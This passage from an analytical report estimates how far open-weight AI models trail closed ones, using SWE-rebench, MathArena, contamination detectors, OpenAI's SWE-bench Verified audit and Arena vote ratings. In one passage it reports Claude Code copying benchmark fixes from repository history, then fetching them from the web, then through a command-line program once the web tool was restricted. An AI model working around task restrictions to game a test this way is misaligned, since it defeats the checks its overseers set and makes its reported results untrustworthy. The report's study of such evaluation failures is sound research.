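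It is safest to calculate the lag within one edition, as in the table above. That requires testers to run old closed models on the new test, and they often stop doing so. SWE-rebench's February table has no score for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5, because the team had withdrawn them. If Opus 4.5 had scored 62.8% or more, the lag would be 81 days instead of 64. If Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, had done so, the lag would be 87 days. Both beat GLM-5 on the January tasks, so this is quite possible. The 64-day figure is therefore a lower bound, apart from the error in the scores.

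Testers could fix this by keeping a few old closed models as reference points until their developers shut them down. This would add to the cost of testing, and SWE-rebench's team already runs about 30 models each month.

The February lag describes only early 2026, because newer editions test later models. According to TheWinCentral, an edition from around June ranked GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. The static test can't measure the lag in recent months because it has become too easy. In September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at 96.4%, a difference of three of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

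### The lag on MathArena

By May 2026, when the MathArena team published *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), new school competitions had become too easy for the best models too. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, two American contests. The team had therefore added much harder tests:

- Apex contains competition problems that the leading models of August 2025 failed, and its companion set contains problems they often failed.
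- ArXivMath asks for the answers to questions taken from new research papers.
- BrokenArXiv asks models to prove statements that the team has altered to make them false. A model passes if it notices the error or admits that it has no proof.

The best open-weight model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026. The table shows the time between that date and the release of the oldest closed model in the team's published comparison that scored at least as high. The final-answer column includes AIME, HMMT and both Apex sets. USAMO is a national olympiad that requires full proofs.

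| | Final-answer | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv | USAMO 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 59.8% | 14.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (best closed) | 92.3% | 74.1% | 71.7% | 98.2% |
| Oldest closed match | Claude Opus 4.6, 78.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 66.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 74.4% |
| Match's release | 5 February | 19 February | 19 February | 19 February |
| Lag | 78 days | 64 days | 64 days | 64 days |

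These are also lower bounds, because the comparison includes no closed model older than Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had led MathArena earlier. If it could match DeepSeek V4 Pro on these tests, the lag would be at least 134 days. It might not, since DeepSeek itself reports that V4 Pro scores higher than GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests.

The overall scores allow a rougher estimate of the lag that doesn't depend on which old models are in the table. The best average rose 39 points in a year, from 45% in May 2025 to 84% in May 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 20 points. Dividing that gap by the yearly gain, as with the ECI, gives 20 / 39 × 12 = 6.2 months. This is only a rough check because percentages don't rise at a constant rate, but it suggests that two months is too short.

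MathArena also stops running old models and predicts their missing results with item response theory. This makes the averages comparable, but if an old model would have done unexpectedly well or badly on a new test, its predicted score can't reflect that.

CAISI's older, static mathematics tests showed almost no lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while tests with fresh questions showed a lag of two months or more. Difficulty explains this contrast better than the age of the questions does. On HMMT February 2026, which is recent but easy for these models, DeepSeek reports 95.2% (LLM Stats' *HMMT Feb 26* (2026)), 2 points below MathArena's figure for GPT-5.5, and the gap is wider on the harder tests.

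The large gaps on BrokenArXiv and USAMO also need careful interpretation. *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that open-weight models are further behind on tests that ask for more than a final answer, and interprets this as a sign that closed models are more useful for real work. But Opus 4.6, a closed model, scored lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro on both tests, with 4.5% on BrokenArXiv and 47% on USAMO. On USAMO, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 scored more than 20 points above every other model compared. On BrokenArXiv, GPT-5.5 was 34 points ahead even of GPT-5.4. USAMO also has only six problems, and the MathArena team warns against using such small tests to rank models.

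A newer test, MathErrataBench in *K2-Horizon* (2026), shows a similar pattern. It measures the share of known errors in mathematics papers that a model finds. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% in November, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5%. GLM-5.3 was therefore 26 points behind the leader but only slightly behind two other strong closed models, Claude Fable 5.1 (51.9%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (53.8%).

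### When is a question really new?

The argument from dates requires knowing when a model's training ended. Developers don't always publish that date, and a single date can be misleading if they add newer material in a later stage of training. SWE-rebench avoids the problem by using the model's release date, which is public and can't be earlier than the end of training. It flags any result that includes tasks older than that date.

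This rule is safe but strict. GPT-5.4 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 both came out after February, so all 57 February tasks were older than the models, even though their developers had probably finished most of the training before then. A new model can't get a clean result until the next edition. MathArena's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5 has the same problem, because both models came out after the 2026 competitions.

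Outsiders can more easily confirm that a test question is new to an open-weight model than to a closed one. A published file of weights doesn't change, so any question written after its publication cannot have been in the model's training data. The developer of a closed model can update it behind an API, and outsiders have to trust that the name still refers to the same version.

New questions also fail to protect a test if the model can look up the answers. AI Engineer's *SWE-rebench* (2026), an account of a talk by Ibragim Badertdinov of Nebius, describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, doing this. The project folder's history still included later changes, and Claude Code found the real fix there and copied it. When the team removed that history, Claude Code fetched the discussion of the fix from the web. When the team restricted the web tool, Claude Code fetched it with a command-line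 program instead. SWE-rebench lists Claude Code only for reference, but any model with internet access could look up answers in the same way.

### Why fresh questions don't catch benchmark-targeting

As with private tests, a developer can prepare a model for next month's questions without knowing what they are. Every SWE-rebench task has a report, a project and a set of tests, and Nebius has published 21,336 Python tasks in this form for training. Badertdinov says frontier labs have used them. Harbor, a site that distributes tests like SWE-rebench, also offers 860 tasks from past editions of the leaderboard.

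Suppose two models each solve 60% of last year's tasks. The first has memorised some of the fixes, so it solves only 45% of this month's tasks. The second has practised on 20,000 similar tasks and still solves 60%. The new tasks expose the first model's memorisation. The second model's score accurately measures how well it fixes reported bugs, but it may overstate how well the model would design a new program or deal with a vague request.

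New questions can also closely resemble old ones. Competition problems often use standard tricks, and two projects can have nearly the same bug. A model that has memorised the solution to an old question may then get credit for solving a new one.

To detect benchmark-targeting, a test needs an unfamiliar kind of task as well as new questions. In early 2026, BrokenArXiv came closer to this than most mathematics tests, because it penalises a model for producing a proof, while most reward it. Closed models also did badly on it. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on USAMO but 38% on BrokenArXiv, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 74% to 16%. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 61% to 14%.

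## Can contamination be checked in closed models as well as in open ones?

New and private questions avoid most contamination, but many published estimates of the lag still depend partly on older public tests. Auditors could correct those estimates if they knew which models had trained on the test questions. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its weights and calculate how likely it is to produce a given text. Customers of a closed model usually get only its written replies, which rules out most known methods of detecting contamination.

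### What each method needs

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Outsiders can rarely do this even for open-weight models, because developers usually publish the weights without the data. Developers can search their own data, but *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) points out that filters can fail because of bugs and that outsiders have to trust the results. Searches for matching phrases also raise false alarms, for example when a benchmark quotes a Wikipedia article that was in the training data anyway.

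Likelihood tests don't need the data. A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, assume that unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that the model rates as very unlikely, while text from its training data contains fewer. Their method, Min-K% Prob, averages the log probabilities of only the least likely k% of tokens:

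Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers those least likely tokens, and E is their number. Shi and colleagues set k to 20, so only two tokens count in a ten-token question. If a model gives those two tokens probabilities of 5% and 10%, the score is (−3.00 − 2.30) / 2 = −2.65. If another model gives its two least likely tokens probabilities of 40% and 50%, the score is −0.80. The second model is more likely to have trained on the question, although it may instead be better at predicting that kind of text.

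Researchers usually grade detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen text from the training data above a randomly chosen text outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The detector Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 on Wikipedia articles across five models. It did worse on short texts, which is a problem because many benchmark questions are short.

Shi and colleagues also used it on GPT-3, a closed model whose interface returned token probabilities, and reached 0.88 on 512-word passages from books. Testers can therefore run this kind of test on a closed model if its developer provides the probabilities. *Gap-K%* (2026) calls such access "gray-box", because the tester sees probabilities but no weights.

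### A worked example of the order test

Oren and colleagues use token probabilities to look for a memorised order of questions. The order usually carries no meaning, so a model that has never seen the benchmark file should find the published order no more likely than a shuffled one. The tester calculates the log probability of the benchmark in its published order and in m shuffled orders. Then:

p = (number of shuffled orders more likely than the published one + 1) / (m + 1)

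If one of 99 shuffled orders beats the published order, p is 2/100, or 0.02. The smallest possible value with 99 shuffles is 0.01, so very strong evidence would take a huge number of them. A second version of the test avoids this by dividing the benchmark into blocks and comparing the published order with the average shuffled order in each block. Here is an invented benchmark with four blocks:

| Block | Log probability, published order | Average log probability, shuffled | Difference |
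| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −410 | −413 | 3 |
| 2 | −395 | −396 | 1 |
| 3 | −402 | −404 | 2 |
| 4 | −388 | −390 | 2 |

The differences average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.82. A t-test, which checks whether an average is reliably above zero, gives t = 2 / (0.82 / √4) = 4.9. With four blocks, p is about 0.008, so an uncontaminated model would produce a result this extreme less than 1% of the time.

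To see how sensitive the test is, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on data that included ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and missed all three that appeared once. They then ran it on five published models and eight benchmarks and found little sign of widespread contamination. The clearest case was Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every open model it examined except the base version of Google's Gemma.

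The order test detects only verbatim copies. It would miss questions that a developer had rewritten before training, and probably any they had shuffled.

### Looking inside the model, or just asking it

Some newer detectors examine a model's internal workings. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compares how contaminated and clean questions affect a model's successive layers. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) uses gradients, which indicate how training on a text would change the model's weights. Both methods require access to the weights.

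The remaining methods need only text, so they work on closed models. A tester can ask a model to complete a test question or recite the answer, or can alter a familiar task and see whether the score falls. However, a model may refuse to recite text it has memorised.

| Method | Access needed | Open-weight model | Closed model that returns only text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching the training data | Data | Only if the developer publishes it | No |
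| Examining layers or gradients | Weights | Yes | No |
| Min-K% Prob | Token probabilities | Yes | No |
| Order test | Token probabilities | Yes | No |
| Asking for a question or answer | Text | Yes | Yes |
| Altering familiar tasks | Text | Yes | Yes |

### Do the methods work on reasoning models?

Developers often teach models to reason in two stages. They first fine-tune the model on worked answers, which a stronger model may have written (distillation). They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at problems. Test questions can enter the training data at either stage.

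In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) contaminated models on purpose. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on half the questions from six benchmarks, with distilled answers. It then scored an average of 8.8 points higher than a model with clean fine-tuning. The best of ten detectors reached an AUC of 0.89, but it needed a reference model trained on similar data. Several simpler likelihood methods averaged about 0.73.

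A short run of reinforcement learning on clean problems then hid much of the evidence. The best detector's score fell to 0.80, and a simple likelihood detector's score fell from 0.75 to 0.61. After a longer run of 156 steps, the simple methods performed close to chance.

Most of the score inflation remained after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues put it at 7.1 points, down from 8.8, but they compared the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. A clean model with the same amount of training scored 40.5%, against 45.6% for the contaminated one, which leaves about 5 points of inflation.

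They trace the loss of evidence to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much one update can change a model. Without clipping, the simple detector's AUC fell by 2 points on a 100-point scale instead of 14. Developers use clipping to keep training stable, so they could hide contamination without meaning to.

Contamination at the end of training was even harder to find. Fine-tuning one finished reasoning model on test questions and distilled answers raised its average score from 48% to 60%, yet almost all the detectors did little better than chance. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had not been trained on, so its confidence no longer distinguished those questions from the ones it had been trained on.

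In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied test questions that enter during reinforcement learning. Min-K% Prob and two other likelihood methods had average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.53. Their own method, Self-Critique, prompts the model for a solution and then for a different one. If the model is uncertain at similar points in both attempts, it may be repeating a line of reasoning that training rewarded. Self-Critique reached an AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another. It needs only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step, which some interfaces provide. This kind of contamination may matter less for scores, since Wang and colleagues found that it gave no clear extra gain in short training runs.

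Even a search of the training data can miss contamination passed on through distillation. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that a contaminated teacher model could pass benchmark knowledge to a student through outputs unrelated to the benchmark, including sequences of numbers. The student's training data would then contain no test questions. If an open-weight developer trained on the outputs of a contaminated closed model, both companies might be unaware that the contamination had spread.

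Gwak and colleagues report that their layer-based method detects contamination better than the output-based methods in models trained with reinforcement learning, so access to the weights helps auditors. But the advantage is smaller than the table above suggests, because the likelihood tests are unreliable on the kinds of model that now lead most benchmarks.

### What auditors found in open-weight models

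The clearest recent evidence comes from models that reproduce test material. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight base models, meaning models that have not yet undergone fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Sometimes the model then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer.

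Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval programming tasks, including a typo in one of them, and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

The researchers estimated the effect on scores by marking every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmark entries fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This correction is harsh, because a model can memorise a question it could have solved anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, which is surely far below its real ability. A model can also have trained on a test without reciting it, so finding no leaked questions doesn't show that the training data were clean.

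Testers can't repeat this method on most closed models. Closed-model developers seldom release base models, and the method requires switching off the signal that normally ends a reply.

Most of these 20 benchmarks are too old to be very relevant to current lags. The same study's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro are more relevant, because that model led the open-weight models in November 2026. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses hidden tests to check a model's work, and Qin and colleagues looked for cases where Kimi stated a rule that was in those tests but not in its instructions. They used an AI judge and one attempt per task.

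| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 |
| Listing its instructions, after the tester had written the start of its reasoning | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 |

A music task asked for a harmonisation in the style of Bach without giving vocal ranges, and Kimi listed the four ranges that the hidden tests used. This is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks, because music textbooks give similar ranges and Kimi could have known them without seeing the tests. An earlier experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker at R40 Research is more convincing. They edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and Kimi kept following the old rule.

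These results cast some doubt on Kimi's leading score of 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If Kimi passed all nine affected tasks only because it knew the hidden rules, and the same share held across the benchmark, its score without that knowledge would be about 53%. That estimate is close to the worst case, counting only the cases the judge caught. The study has no comparable figures for closed models, and outsiders usually can't write the start of a closed model's reasoning or read all of it. The study therefore can't show whether Kimi gained more from contamination than its closed rivals.

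Altering familiar tasks is a fairer comparison because it needs only the models' text output. Qin and colleagues ran two open-weight models on 89 coding tasks and on modified versions from MaxxBench. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The modified tasks may also be harder, so measuring any effect on the lag would require running closed models in the same harness and comparing the drops.

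### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed public evidence of contamination in closed models comes from one of their developers, OpenAI. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company would stop reporting scores on that benchmark.

In the first part of the audit, at least six engineers independently reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix could fail, but a model that remembered the original fix could supply the right name. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that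 introduced a parameter the task required but didn't state.

In the second part, GPT-5 questioned the closed models GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, tests and original fix, and it could change its approach over 15 turns. One AI judge rated how much each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Staff then reviewed the strongest examples by hand. All three models reproduced an original fix or exact details of a task description for at least some tasks.

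The published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini received only a task's ID number and gave the correct change to a rule for usernames.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a task description and wrote the missing line of code, including a condition about passwords that the hint didn't mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 recited several lines of code and the comment above them. But the original fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the project's public code, and a model taking the test would have had them in front of it. This shows that Claude had memorised some of the project, but it is weak evidence that it had memorised the answer.

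Outsiders can compare these replies with the original fixes, which are public, and can send the same prompts while the models remain available. They can't tell how common contamination was, because OpenAI didn't publish a rate for each model. They would also find it hard to check the clue in GPT-5.2's reasoning, since OpenAI normally shows customers only summaries of that reasoning.

The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of rivals, especially open-source ones. However, the audit found contamination in OpenAI's own model and didn't test any open-weight models.

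The audit can also be used to compare closed and open models. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%) are flawed, so a model with no memory of the fixes should struggle to score much above 84%. Yet on Vals AI's September list, the closed Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 both scored above 96%. A good guess may be enough to pass some of the flawed tasks, but it seems likely that contamination raised both scores by similar amounts.

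OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Using its audit method, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI later reported that frontier scores on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise could come from better models, targeting of the benchmark or contamination, and the scores alone can't show which.

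### Why a clean result means less for a closed model

Suppose five of ten open-weight models and five of ten closed models are contaminated. Suppose also that tests that use the weights catch 80% of contaminated models, text-only tests catch 20%, and neither kind flags an uncontaminated model.

| | Open-weight | Closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contaminated models | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Caught by the tests | 4 | 1 |
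| Contaminated models among those not caught | 1 of 6 (17%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |

An auditor would find four times as many contaminated open-weight models as closed ones, even though contamination was equally common in both groups. An open-weight model that passed the audit would probably be clean, but passing would lower a closed model's risk of contamination only from 50% to 44%. If analysts lowered scores only where they had proof of contamination, they would penalise open-weight models more and overstate the lag.

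Real detection rates are unknown, and the experiments on reasoning models suggest that 80% is optimistic. A fair correction would use the same text-only test on closed and open-weight models, even if more powerful tests were available for the latter.

### Who sees the private questions?

Closed models also make it harder to keep a test private. A tester can download an open-weight model and run it on a computer with no internet connection. Testing a closed model requires sending every question to servers run by the developer or a cloud host. The company can promise not to keep the questions, but the tester has little way to check.

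Sending test questions to a closed model for the first time can't help that model, since its training is already finished, but it could help the developer's later models. The semi-private ARC-AGI puzzles carry this risk because testers have sent them to several closed developers over successive releases. The developers don't receive the official answers, but their staff could solve the puzzles themselves. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath material is a more direct exposure, though it involves only one developer. Neither kind of access proves that a company trained on the questions.

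If exposure raised closed models' scores, it would make the lag look longer. Suppose a closed model reaches 40% on a private test in January because its developer has seen the questions. Without that exposure, it would have reached 40% in March. If an open-weight model reaches 40% in September, the measured lag is eight months instead of six.

On FrontierMath, analysts could check how much OpenAI's access to the problems affects the measured lag by leaving out OpenAI's models and measuring from the date another closed developer reached the same score. That would also remove any lead OpenAI had earned fairly, so the result would be a lower bound on the lag. The same check wouldn't work on ARC-AGI, because most of the leading closed developers have received its puzzles.

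## What do leaderboards based on human votes show?

Arena is a public website where visitors ask whatever they like and judge the answers themselves. Because it has no fixed questions, it is hard to contaminate. The site opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, according to *Arena (AI platform)*, and later became LMArena. MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) dates its present name to January 2026.

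Each visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two models the site chooses. The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the votes. The visitor learns the models' names only after voting, so a model's reputation can't sway the result. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes on 427 models, according to Arena (2026).

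### How votes become ratings

A model's share of wins depends on which opponents it met, so Arena can't rank models by that share alone. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compares this use to ranking sports teams, with each language model as a player and each vote as the result of a match. Every model has a rating, R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

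P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

For a lead of 50 points, the exponent is −0.125, and 10^(−0.125) is 0.75. The chance of winning is therefore 1 / 1.75, or 57%.

| Lead in points | Share of votes won |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

As in item response theory, models can be compared indirectly, here through the opponents they share. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 57% against C, A is rated 100 points above B and 150 above C. A should then win about 70% of its votes against C. A program fits all the ratings together. People call these scores Elo-style because the scale resembles the Elo ratings used in chess. CAISI's ratings use a similar scale, but a lead there multiplies a model's odds of solving a task, not of winning a vote.

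### A small gap in points and a long one in months

On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points. The top 15 entries were all closed models, and the last of them scored 1,493. The open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 1,481. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, ranked above it in mid-November on the version of the leaderboard that excludes ties, so the best open-weight score on the main leaderboard could be from 1,481 to 1,493.

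Arena also has a web-development board, where two models build what the visitor asks for and the visitor votes on the results. The table includes the board's January edition, from LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026), and its February and June editions, from Arena. The row for coding prompts comes from a category of Arena's text board.

| Board | Date in 2026 | Best closed | Best open-weight | Gap | Closed model's expected share of votes |
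| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 22 November | 1,527 | 1,481–1,493 | 34–46 | 55–57% |
| Text, coding prompts | 14 May | 1,563 | 1,527 | 36 | 55% |
| Web development | 9 January | 1,511 | 1,444 | 67 | 60% |
| Web development | 12 February | 1,567 | 1,449 | 118 | 66% |
| Web development | 19 June | 1,654 | 1,593 | 61 | 59% |

A small gap in points on the text board corresponds to a long lag in time. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, still scores 1,496 or 1,503 depending on its setting, and no open-weight model has reached either score. On 22 November the lag was at least 290 days, or nine and a half months. If MiMo's 1,481 is the best open-weight score, the first closed model at that level was probably Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which would make the lag about a year. A Google model that was probably Gemini 3 Pro had 1,486 points on Arena's board of 26 February. By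 comparison, Raschka's lag on the Progress Index is 93 days.

The web development leaderboard shows the reverse. The open-weight GLM-5.2 was 61 points behind in June, but its score of 1,593 was above the top score of 1,567 on 12 February. If the scale didn't shift in between, closed models passed 1,593 only after that date, so the lag was at most about four months.

The two boards differ because their top scores rise at different speeds. The leading web development score rose 87 points in the four months to June, while the leading text score rose only 24 points between late February and late November. At the text board's pace, a five-point error in a model's rating changes the estimated lag by about two months, so the board's lag estimates are very imprecise.

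Human votes may also fail to reflect much of the recent progress of closed models. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in November but scores 1,502 on the text board, level with the nine-month-old Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra isn't in the top 15. The skills that closed developers have improved most this year seem to matter little to people voting on everyday chat.

### Stanford's two comparisons

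Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Arena's text ratings to track the gaps between closed and open-weight models and between American and Chinese models over time. The last column of the table below applies the formula above.

| Comparison | Date | Leader | Trailing model | Gap | Leader's expected share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed and open-weight | May 2023 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73% |
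| Closed and open-weight | August 2024 | Not named | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51% |
| Closed and open-weight | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |
| US and China | February 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 51% |
| US and China | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | 39 | 56% |

The near-tie in August 2024 agrees with the ECI, on which Llama 3.1 405B was about level with the best closed model that summer. The gap then reopened as closed developers released reasoning models. The November figure of 34 to 46 points suggests that the gap has narrowed slightly since March, if at all.

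In March the best Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, a closed model, so the gap for Chinese models (39 points) was smaller than the gap for open-weight models (49 points). Stanford HAI's summary describes the Chinese gap as effectively closed and the open-weight gap as reopened. That contrast is too strong, because a 10-point difference amounts to about one vote in a hundred.

Stanford HAI also gives the gaps as percentages, such as 3.4% for the 49 points in March. These percentages mean very little because the zero on the scale is arbitrary, as it is on the ECI. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the 3.4% to 2%.

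### Why votes make the gap look small

Easy prompts shrink the measured gap between models, as saturated tests do when they are included in an average score. If voters have no preference on half the prompts, a 100-point lead on the other half shrinks to 50 points on the leaderboard. In November 2025, Arena added a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these prompts separate models more sharply.

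On hard prompts, voters may not know the right answer. A voter who can't follow the mathematics might prefer a confident proof of a false statement to a reply that points out the error. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. This may partly explain why the gap was larger in web development, where voters can see whether a page works.

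Counting ties also narrows the gap between ratings. Suppose a closed model gets 40 votes out of 100, an open-weight model gets 30, and 30 are ties. If each tie counts as half a win for both, the closed model scores 55% and leads by 35 rating points. Without the ties, it wins 40 out of 70, or 57%, and leads by 50.

Arena's own boards show an effect of about this size. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was 46 points behind the leader on the default board of 18 November, and what appears to be the same model was 61 points behind on the mid-November board without ties. Other models' distances from the leader grew by a similar proportion, so leaving out ties mostly stretches the scale. It has little effect on the time lag because the order of the models stays much the same.

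Since May 2026 Arena has also counted some votes from people who had started a conversation with a single model. The site replaces that model with two randomly chosen ones for part of the conversation. These votes exclude ties, and the prompts tend to be longer and harder. Both differences should widen the gap in points even if no model changes. The gap fell slightly from March to November, and without these votes it could have fallen slightly more.

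Careless votes narrow the measured gap, because a random vote is as likely to go to the weaker model as to the stronger one. Arena has filtered out users with statistically unusual voting patterns since September 2025. It also tries to remove votes where an answer revealed the model's identity. Those votes can widen or narrow the gap, depending on which model benefits from its reputation.

### Style control

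Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, even when the content is no better. A developer can therefore gain votes by training a model to write more and use more headings, lists and bold text. Arena's correction, style control, adds these features to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + S) / 400))

Here S is A's advantage from style, in points. The fit estimates how much each style feature is worth from how votes change when the two answers differ in length or formatting. Suppose an open-weight model is 50 points worse than a closed one in content, but its longer answers are worth 20 points. It wins 46% of the votes, so its deficit appears to be 30 points. If the fit estimates the value of length correctly, style control raises the measured deficit to 50 points.

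Style could widen or narrow the measured gap, depending on whether voters prefer the style of closed or open-weight models. In September 2026 it made little difference. On Arena's board without style control, the best closed model scored 1,508 and the best open-weight model 1,475, a gap of 33 points. On the default board from around the same time, which controls for style, Claude Fable 5 had the top score of 1,506 and the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash had 1,475, so the gap was at most 31 points. Length and formatting don't seem to have been hiding a larger open-weight deficit.

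Style control can wrongly lower a model's score when its longer answers are better because they contain more useful information. It also doesn't directly measure friendliness or flattery, which developers can tune too.

### Private testing and unequal access

Singh and colleagues (2025) argued that the site's practices favoured a few large developers. They found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

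Choosing the highest score from many versions of a model inflates that score even if all the versions are equally good. On Arena's November board without ties, a rating based on about 3,000 votes has a margin of error of 13 points. If a company tests 27 equally good versions with that margin, the highest score will be about 13 points too high on average, roughly a third of the present gap on the text board. Private testing widens the gap if closed developers do more of it than open-weight developers, and narrows it if they do less.

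Closed models also appeared in more of the matches, and Arena removed fewer of them from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can use this data to learn what visitors ask and which answers they prefer, so unequal access should widen the gap.

To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose by up to 112% in relative terms. An AI judge scores that test, so the gain in human votes could be much smaller. A large company with plenty of its own chat data would probably also gain less.

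LMArena disputed the findings, replying that any developer could submit more models for testing and that it published scores only for released models. Under that policy, a developer could still release the version that had been luckiest in testing.

In September 2025 LMArena added a rule that deals with this better. If a model took part anonymously before its release, its score now carries a "preliminary" label until enough new votes have come in. New votes should gradually remove the effect of luck, but not the benefit of having tuned a model to voters' tastes, because the new voters are likely to have similar tastes.

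### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of tuning for votes is Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. Meta advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, enough for second place. That score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation and that the public couldn't download. The version with published weights ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, and by 22 November 2026 it ranked 260th of 427.

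LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Stanford HAI notes that critics also accused Meta of training on benchmark questions, and that Meta disputed the criticism.

Using the score of 1,417 to measure the lag would have made open-weight models look much closer to the frontier than they were. Style control could have corrected only part of this error, because it doesn't adjust for the experimental version's chattier tone. The reliable way to avoid the error is to test the published weights.

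## How far behind are open-weight models in the length of task they can finish?

Votes on everyday chat are weak evidence of whether a model can do hours of work without help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for an hour.

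### How METR measures a time horizon

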